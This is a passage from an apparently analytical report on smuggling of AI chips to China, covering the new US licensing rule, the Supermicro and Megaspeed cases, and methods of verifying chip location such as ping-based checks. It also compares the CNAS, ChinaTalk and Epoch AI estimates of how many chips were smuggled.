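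The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, a 64% increase on the year before. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, it requested $450 million. Congress decides how much BIS gets, and Avellar expects that even the full amount would be too little for the agency's workload. BIS also uses old technology, so new staff would still be slow to spot a shell company.

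For that reason Avellar favours checks that private companies can do alongside BIS. Exporters could do them voluntarily or as a condition of a licence. Independent auditors accredited by BIS could also do them, but no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would need to have more to lose from approving a bad buyer than from disappointing the exporter that pays them. The threat of losing their accreditation might be enough, if BIS checked some of their work and was willing to revoke it.

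CNAS also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, which would bring in information without hiring many more investigators. A sales manager may know that a buyer is a front even when every document looks normal. By CNAS's figures, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill for a similar export-control programme in April 2025. This seems one of the better ideas, because it would give employees a reason to report what their employer would prefer not to know.

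### From trusting the buyer to licensing the country

Until November 2026, a sale to Malaysia required a licence only if something about the buyer or its plans triggered the requirement, such as a Chinese parent company. The seller decided whether anything did, and if it found nothing, BIS usually had no chance to object before the chips left. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. The paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left the United States because exports to those countries did not require a licence then.

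The rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November now requires a licence for sales in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, even if the seller finds no Chinese parent company. American buyers are exempt. The licence is required because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

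Under this rule, the seller would have needed a licence from BIS to ship to the appliance company's shell, even if it had found no Chinese parent. A BIS official could then have asked why a new Malaysian company wanted 2,400 H100s. If the seller had shipped without a licence, prosecutors could have established that the sale required one without showing that the seller knew who owned the buyer.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia, for example, now has a reason to investigate shell companies it might otherwise have ignored.

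CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) emphasises the added scrutiny of sales to data centres that rent out their chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the rule is likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand. Both articles discuss the restrictions on remote access described earlier. These restrictions depend on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, so they still rely on good due diligence. The accompanying ownership checks are compulsory, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 only recommended them.

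Requiring licences for five countries will not stop smugglers from shipping through others. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. India is not on the new list. The licence requirement also would not have applied to the domestic sales to Janford or the Houston company. And BIS will have to read many more applications, often with little evidence beyond the seller's own documents. If it approves most of them without checking, it will have a useful record of who claimed to be buying but will do little to stop smuggling.

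BIS has gone further with chip factories than with sellers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. In January 2025 BIS began presuming that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A similar presumption for every server buyer would be hard to administer, because the server trade has far more customers to investigate than a chip factory does. It would be more practical for very large orders from new companies.

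### The cost to the industry

On 30 November, with congressional hearings on export controls scheduled for the same week, Nvidia said it would create a compliance post. According to EconoTimes, the officer will report to the chief executive and the board. That reporting line could help if a salesperson wants to ship a large order and a compliance officer wants to hold it. It will do less to control sales by distributors unless Nvidia also makes them disclose their customers.

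Chip companies have reasons not to want much more checking than this. CSIS says extra compliance means spending on staff, audits and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams, with no clear commercial benefit. It also reports the concern that foreign customers will switch to suppliers outside the United States if American chips come with too much oversight. Most of this argument is about proposals to build location checks into chips. Customers would probably object more to a device that reports on them for years than to a few questions about ownership before a sale. But companies can also lose sales through delays and refused licences, which honest buyers in Malaysia now face because of smuggling.

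The cost of checking a buyer looks small relative to a large order. A $50,000 investigation would add 0.04% to the price of a $120 million purchase, but 25% to the price of a $200,000 server. It therefore makes sense to check small buyers quickly and large or unfamiliar ones thoroughly. CSIS similarly proposes that trusted companies could verify their end users voluntarily and get simpler export conditions in return.

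Lost sales are a weaker objection to checking buyers while demand for chips exceeds supply. If Nvidia refuses a doubtful buyer, it can usually sell the chips to someone else. Customers also have few good alternatives for now, since China makes comparatively few AI chips. Both conditions could change within a few years, and then an American seller that asked more questions than its foreign competitors would lose some business.

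Companies already audit some customers. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in one such audit in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at dummy servers.

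## Confirming where chips are after the sale

Inspectors counted 2,107 servers in person in August 2025, but if prosecutors are right, they were deceived. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the smugglers allegedly sent the real servers to China and kept "non-working, physical replicas" for the inspectors to see. An invoice or a registry entry would have been no more reliable, because both depend on what the owner reports.

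Inspectors can tell a replica from a working server with little effort. If each of the 2,107 machines had contained eight H100s, together they would have drawn about 25 megawatts when running, whereas fakes draw no power. An inspector could also choose a few servers at random, switch them on and run a calculation on them. By the sampling formula given earlier, testing 22 servers would give a 90% chance of finding a fake if one in ten was fake. Reading serial numbers off labels is a much weaker check because anyone can move a label.

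### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and a third defendant, Sun, with smuggling Supermicro servers to China. Sun pleaded guilty in November. On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an updated indictment of Liaw and Chang that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. According to the department, Shao financed the purchase of servers and coordinated their shipment to China.

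The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At $200,000 for a server with eight H100s, that would be 12,500 servers, or 100,000 GPUs. The real number may be lower because newer servers cost more.

Sun's guilty plea does not prove the charges against the other three, which are still allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial, Chang is at large and the Justice Department calls Shao a fugitive (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The new indictment refers to a publicly traded American server manufacturer without naming Supermicro (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). It does not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*,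 2026).

### Megaspeed's imports and the chips on site

Prosecutors allege that Shao's companies were a front for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and for customers in China. Megaspeed had already attracted attention because it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but a catalogue of the GPUs at its data centres listed only about 86,000.

The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. If each was at least as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six days at 40% utilisation. The gap doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled them. Some could have been in transit, in a warehouse or at a site that nobody visited, and Megaspeed could have resold others legally. An investigator who compares customs records with a catalogue of what was in the building that day can learn how many chips to look for, but not where they went.

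Megaspeed has denied breaking US export rules. Nvidia said in 2025 that its visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no sign of diversion, but it later put the company on a do-not-ship list. Huang told senators that Nvidia did this because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes, according to Fortune's coverage of the hearing, which Oreskovic cites. Inspectors have to record the contents of a box they can't open as unknown, even if the label is convincing.

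Huang has also acknowledged a romantic relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025. The relationship is a good reason to have someone other than the seller carry out the inspection, or at least check the results, though it doesn't show that Nvidia's inspectors overlooked anything.

Huang's account of the problem has changed. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares two of his statements. In May 2025, he denied any diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," and blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

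### Five ways to check a chip's location

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five methods of checking a chip's location. The comparison covers whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to be useful, the owner can't easily fake it, and the check can be done again later. Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner.

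The table lists the three versions of geolocation, the fifth method, separately. Its third column gives an example of how an owner might try to cheat.

| Method | What happens | How an owner might cheat | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site | Show them replicas | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts selected chips to an inspector | Bring a smuggled chip back in time to post it | No |
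| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film replicas or a different site | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software reports which chips the owner's servers contain | Alter the reports | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals give a position | Broadcast false satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | Make the connection appear to come from elsewhere | No |
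| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time how long signals take to reach the chip and return | Copy the chip's secret key to another machine | Yes |

None of the methods that failed were secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which at present means physical inspections or pings.

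The dummy servers show that a physical inspection meets the security criterion only if the inspectors choose which machines to test and the test requires something a replica cannot do. An inspector who only walks through a data centre and counts boxes learns little more than they would from a video call.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the usual error of GPS as 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for pings. But equipment that costs as little as $200 can send false signals that make a GPS receiver report the wrong position. The receiver also needs a clear view of the sky, which data centres rarely offer. Methods based on mobile masts or wifi routers can be accurate to within 500 metres in a city, but they rely on infrastructure that an owner can imitate, and they normally require an antenna on the chip.

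### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based verification uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A check works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs this number with a secret key that only it should have, and sends the answer back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip's key produced the answer, and records how long the round trip took.
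4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
5. Other servers repeat the check. The chip must be within the maximum distance of all of them.

The random number prevents the owner from recording an old answer and playing it back. The conversion in the fourth step is

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is over 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there, regardless of its owner's paperwork.

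The chip might not be in Singapore either, since Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City and Bangkok are all within 1,500 kilometres. To narrow the area, a verifier needs a faster answer or more servers.

Light travels about a third more slowly through ordinary optical fibre than in a vacuum, at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second. The table shows the limits at both speeds.

| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance through ordinary fibre | Does it rule out mainland China? |
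|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal went through ordinary fibre |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | No |

A cautious verifier would use the light-speed column, because some radio links and newer kinds of fibre are faster than ordinary fibre. Cables rarely follow a straight line and equipment along the way adds delays, so a chip is often much closer than its response time would allow. But it would be a mistake for the verifier to allow for this by assuming typical internet speeds. IAPS warns that a smuggler could answer faster than the verifier expects by using dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no other traffic. If the verifier assumed that signals effectively travel at 100,000 kilometres a second, it would conclude from a 10-millisecond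 answer that the chip was within 500 kilometres, when through dark fibre it could be 1,000 kilometres away.

The same delays make honest owners look suspicious. If an internet provider sends a Singapore chip's traffic through Tokyo, the round trip will take more than 50 milliseconds even though the chip is in the right place. The verifier should send many pings and use the fastest answer, since congestion can slow a signal but can't make it faster than light. If every answer is slow, the check is inconclusive and doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

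Servers also have to be close to the chips they check. Tokyo is about 1,100 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a chip's answer to a server there has to arrive within about 7 milliseconds to exclude China. For a server in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the border, the limit is about 1 millisecond. To cover most of the world's exported chips, a verifier will need many servers and will have to protect them from tampering.

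### Proving where a chip is not

Using pings to enforce export controls is easier than using them to find a chip's exact location, because the owner only has to prove that the chip is outside China. One fast answer to a ping from Singapore, for example, is enough. A smuggler in China can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem further from Singapore. Relaying the ping through a computer in Singapore doesn't help either, because the relay still has to wait for the chip in China to answer.

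A treaty inspector may need to know whether a chip is still in the data centre its owner declared. This is harder to check because the owner can delay the answers to different servers by different amounts to make the chip appear to be somewhere else. IAPS considers this an unresolved problem. Even if the owner doesn't cheat, CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An area with a radius of 20 miles can contain dozens of data centres. Pings could help an inspector notice that chips had moved to another region, but someone would still have to visit to find the building.

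Pings are better at detecting changes. If a chip has answered a particular server in 3 milliseconds for months and suddenly takes 12, its owner may have moved it. A new network connection could have the same effect, so IAPS treats such a change only as a reason to investigate.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip cannot answer a ping if it is switched off, still in its box, broken, or in a data centre with no outside connection. If Megaspeed's chips had been able to answer pings, a verifier could have confirmed the locations of those that were running and online, but would still have had to ask about the others.

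A missing signal from a chip is a useful warning if a registry shows that the chip should be working. But CNAS estimates that about 5% of chips fail each year, and spare chips and servers awaiting installation send no signal either. Inspectors would have to decide how many chips without a signal an owner could have before they visited.

One way to discourage owners from letting their chips stop reporting their location is a region lock, which stops a chip from working unless it regularly proves that it is in an allowed place. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in the region where they were sold. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained where it was. A lock would make a smuggled chip much less useful, but it would also be much more intrusive than a ping. If the verification servers failed, the lock could shut down an honest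 customer's data centre.

US officials have also secretly placed location trackers, which work even when the chips aren't running, in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a warehouse or forwarding company that no ping would find. But it is attached to the packaging or the server, so a smuggler who finds it can remove it or leave it behind. Officials also have to choose the right shipment in advance, so trackers are useful for investigating a known suspect but poorly suited to monitoring millions of chips.

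Pings also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Both would pass the same test, so the verifier needs the cloud company's customer records to tell them apart.

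### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

A verifier trusts an answer because it contains the chip's signature. If smugglers copy the secret key, they can send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to give fast, correctly signed answers in its place.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose instead identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, which could draw on the manufacturing irregularities mentioned earlier. An ordinary computer in Singapore would not have the missing GPU's fingerprint.

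In small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. This is promising, but telling apart millions of nearly identical chips is much harder. An error rate of one in 10,000 would probably not show up in a small experiment, yet it would produce 500 mistakes among 5 million exported chips. The fingerprint also has to stay recognisable as the chip heats up and ages. And the verifier must change its questions often enough that a smuggler can't measure the fingerprint once and have another computer imitate it.

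Keys can still be useful before fingerprinting is ready. A smuggler has to extract the key from every chip and keep a machine in the right country that uses it to respond to location checks. If that costs $100 per chip, it will hardly affect a trade in chips worth $25,000 each. If it costs $10,000 and ruins some of the chips, many smugglers will switch to other goods. Feldgoise expects location verification to deter some smuggling by raising costs, but says nobody can know exactly how much.

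### Comparing pings with inspections

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two acceptable methods, pings and physical inspections. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Based on rough numbers from earlier proposals, a software ping system could find missing chips at a much lower cost per chip than random inspections. The inspection programme based on CNAS's 2023 plan would cost a little over $12 million a year and make about 7,200 random checks. If 3,200 of 5 million exported chips were missing, those checks would find about 4.6 of them a year, at roughly $2.6 million each. Cost per chip found is a slightly unfair measure of random checks, which are meant to show whether many chips are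 missing. IAPS thinks a ping system that needs only new software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. If it identified just 1% of the missing chips, or 32, the cost would be about $31,000 each.

Pings are cheaper than inspections because an inspector has to travel to each site, while almost all the cost of pings is in building the system. Once the servers are running, checking another chip costs very little, and the system can check every connected chip several times a day.

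However, the 10 million scenarios come from a model, not from observation. Nobody knows how many smuggled chips there are, so any model of this kind has to assume a number, along with how often each method will catch them. Across the range of assumptions that CSET chose, pings find more smuggled chips per dollar than the alternative, but they could still find very few.

The measure also leaves out deterrence, which Feldgoise says is unknowable, and what happens after a chip is found to be missing. A ping can produce a lead, but an investigator has to act on it. Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. This combination seems right, because pings could reduce the list of sites to visit from hundreds to a few, and inspectors could then open the boxes.

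### The Chip Security Act

US law does not require AI chips to report where they are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change that. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after export.

As introduced, the bill would have required exported high-performance chips to include "chip security mechanisms". According to CSIS, these could include export certificates, software to confirm that a chip was genuine and regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. This reporting duty might help even without new technology, because sellers often have little reason to pass on their suspicions.

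Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, co-sponsored the bill in the House. A committee version followed in March 2026. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill's tracking requirements. By November, the bill's toughest option was a ping-based system that would require a GPU to signal its location when it came online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

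A check at start-up would be less frequent than continuous tracking, but it could still catch most moves. Nobody can ship a server to another country while it is running, so the chip would have to start up again at its new location. The check would miss a smuggled chip that was kept off the internet, unless the chip could not work without a connection.

Supporters then tried to add the bill to the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. None of its nine divisions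 has a title about chips or export controls, but the location requirement could still be a section within a broader division such as "Other Matters".

### Is it feasible?

In its March letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private, responding in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it. His account is still plausible, because Nvidia already offers its customers a version of such tracking.

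In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, the company said that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The free software combines server data with the time that signals take to travel to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

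That trial is substantial, but it covers only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The new requirement will increase the number, but Nvidia has not given a start date. The requirement also doesn't apply to buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as an appliance company with a shell in Malaysia. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

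Critics have a stronger case against tracking every chip everywhere. Tech Policy Press argues that this would take vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification, which do not exist today. The objection is strong against tracking exact positions in real time, but weaker against a test that only has to show that a chip in Singapore isn't in China. That test needs a handful of servers and some software. The critics are right, though, that even knowing a chip's exact location would reveal little about who controls it.

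### Security and foreign customers' trust

Any function that lets an outsider contact a chip gives hackers something to attack. A list of chip locations would also be valuable to spies. The risk depends a good deal on the design. A chip that only signs random numbers doesn't have to reveal what it is calculating, and the verifier doesn't need any power to shut it down. IAPS stresses that this kind of system would let owners prove roughly where their chips are without permitting invasive monitoring. A region lock, however, has to be able to disable the chip, so a hacker who gained control of the lock could do the same.

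Foreign customers may not care about this distinction. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would damage global trust in American technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

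China had a reason to make American chips look unsafe, since it wants its companies to buy from Huawei. But customers elsewhere could reasonably worry that a location check introduced to stop smuggling might later let Washington switch off their data centres. Publishing the software's code and letting independent experts test it would help ease that worry. So would a law that allowed location checks but prohibited remote shutdown, although the ban on shutdown would also benefit smugglers.

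The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that location checks could increase American exports. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and looser ones that allow large-scale smuggling. A data centre in Malaysia that could prove its chips were still nearby would give BIS a reason to approve its next order more quickly. Customers' willingness to accept the checks will probably depend on getting those faster approvals, because they would gain very little from installing the software if they still had to wait months for a licence.

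## Estimating how many chips escape the records

Nobody has counted the chips that monitoring has missed, because smugglers don't report their sales and most exported chips don't yet have to pass any location check. Researchers estimate the number from known smuggling cases and from what chip sellers in China tell reporters. These estimates are the main quantitative evidence of how well present monitoring works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed, gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e of computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

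Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, and investigators may notice it at either point. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It scales up the known cases of diversion, and it multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. (The market is grey because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips.) Both estimates are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, to show how widely the results vary.

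### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The twelve cases involve about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student and six chips. Almost 90% of the computing power comes from the Supermicro servers (141,000 H100e) and the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000 H100e).

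Epoch AI then guesses what share of all smuggling these cases represent. It uses a range of 10–80%, with a median of 25%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It has no direct evidence for this, so it relies on detection rates for other financial crimes. By the figures it cites, investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects them to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender once also exposes the earlier shipments.

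The table divides the alleged total by three detection rates. The last column does the same after allowing for Epoch AI's main doubts about the allegations.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the main discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |

The detection rate alone can change the answer eightfold, and it is the number Epoch AI knows least about.

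Epoch AI's median from this method is 530,000 H100e, less than half of what simple division at 25% gives, because Epoch AI doesn't take the allegations at face value. For Supermicro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. The March indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers there, although it also alleges that most of what the pass-through company ordered went to China. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's March announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", whereas Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips implies about 10,000 servers. For Megaspeed, where the only evidence in April came from the press, Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of the missing 50,000 GPUs.

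The midpoints of those two ranges, plus the smaller cases, come to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI then subtracts roughly another 20% for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves 153,000. Dividing this by 25% gives the 610,000 in the table. Epoch AI also doubts some of the smaller cases, which may be why its own median is lower. Its 90% interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is very close to the range in the last column.

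### Counting sellers in China

For 2024, Epoch AI takes the main inputs to its grey-market estimate from CNAS. CNAS began with the 70 or so sellers that the *Wall Street Journal* had found online, and found a similar number in its own search. It assumed that the true number could be half or double that, a range of 38 to 150. Some shops may have nothing to sell, one dealer may run several shops, and the biggest dealers may not advertise. The *Journal*'s reporters could confirm only 25 of their 70.

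The number of chips each seller handles is even less certain. CNAS estimates 17 to 1,000 a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. The low end matches the average in its tally of news reports, and the high end allows for dealers who regularly make large sales. If 70 sellers each handled 200 chips a year, the market would total 14,000 chips, and if they each handled 12,000, it would total 840,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1,600 chips a year per seller, so 75 sellers would handle roughly 120,000.

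Some companies arrange smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with a range of 57–96%, and scales up the total to include the rest. That would raise an estimate of 120,000 chips to about 146,000.

Epoch AI's simulation also treats sellers' volumes as partly correlated, giving each seller its own random variation and adding a shock that affects the whole market. If the volumes varied independently, some sellers' good years would cancel out others' bad years, and the total would look far too precise. Using one random number for every seller would make the range unrealistically wide.

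For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also raised its upper estimate of each seller's volume to an annual rate of 40,000 chips for April to July, when the United States had banned exports of the H20 to China. The *Financial Times* found that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

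This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. As a rough check, the *Financial Times* investigation found more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in a few months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would come to around 180,000, well under half of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The newspaper's figure was a minimum, so the gap doesn't refute the estimate, but it does show how much of the estimate comes from unreported sales.

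### Combining the two methods

Epoch AI averages the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain actual quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the grey-market result. Both simulations occasionally produce very large totals, which put their means well above their medians, and averaging pulls the combined median up.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because it often combines a high result from one simulation with a low result from the other. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but less so if they share the same errors. If Epoch AI had instead pooled the results, on the view that either method might be right, the interval would have run from about 200,000 to about 2 million.

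Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. This is a little too strong, because its interval starts at 290,000 and its diversion method alone allows for 180,000.

By Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e would make smuggled chips roughly a third of the country's total. The share would be about a fifth at the bottom of the estimate's interval and well over half at the top, so smuggling could be a useful supplement for Chinese developers or their main source of computing power.

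### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS published its estimate for 2024 in June 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which appeared after the Supermicro charges of March 2026. (Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, evidently by mistake.)

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – |
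| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (169,000 chips) | 480,000 H100e (280,000 chips) | 663,000 H100e |

CNAS's 90% interval for 2024 runs from roughly 17,000 to 770,000 chips. In October 2023, the same two researchers had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The CNAS median is eleven times as high, mostly because journalists had since uncovered much larger deals.

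The survey of 132 online listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards, gives the CNAS estimate only limited support. CNAS's stock figures imply about 100,000 GPUs across all the listings. But only some sellers on one of the three sites gave a figure, a few may have been lying, and two sellers could have advertised the same servers. A seller's stock also doesn't show how many chips it sells in a year. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

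CNAS also modelled a second route, in which a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips openly and secretly sends some to China. It assumed that one to ten such companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. It estimated only a 20% chance that this was a major route in 2024. Megaspeed, whose missing GPUs were 37% of its known imports, would fit this description quite well if the allegations are true.

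ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024, counting each chip as one H100e, and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges appeared. To get its interval for the two years combined, 193,500 to 1.345 million H100e, it added the two lower limits and, separately, the two upper limits. That makes sense only if an error in one year comes with a similar error in the other.

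For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but over 50% more computing power, because it assumes that roughly half the chips were newer models (B200s or B300s).

The three estimates share too many sources to confirm one another, even though they appear to agree. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI's grey-market method uses CNAS's figures for the number of sellers and their volumes, so if CNAS overestimated the average seller's volume, all three estimates are too high. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Supermicro case and the *Financial Times* investigation.

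Epoch AI's diversion method is the most independent part of the estimate, because it uses named cases and doesn't require a count of sellers. Its median is within about a third of the grey-market median. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both intervals are so wide that they would also have overlapped if the true total were 300,000 or 1.5 million.

ChinaTalk also compared its count of supply with a colleague's independent estimate of the computing power China would need to train and run its models. The two totals were almost the same, at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's total includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI's study leaves out because renting is not smuggling. The match is very weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the total. If twice as many were smuggled, the total would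 still be less than 3.3 million, well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### Did Epoch AI count some chips twice?

In April 2026, Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases. It noted that Megaspeed seemed to get its chips from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, and that it appeared not to be the pass-through company in the Supermicro indictment. The December indictment connects the two cases, so both entries could include some of the same chips.

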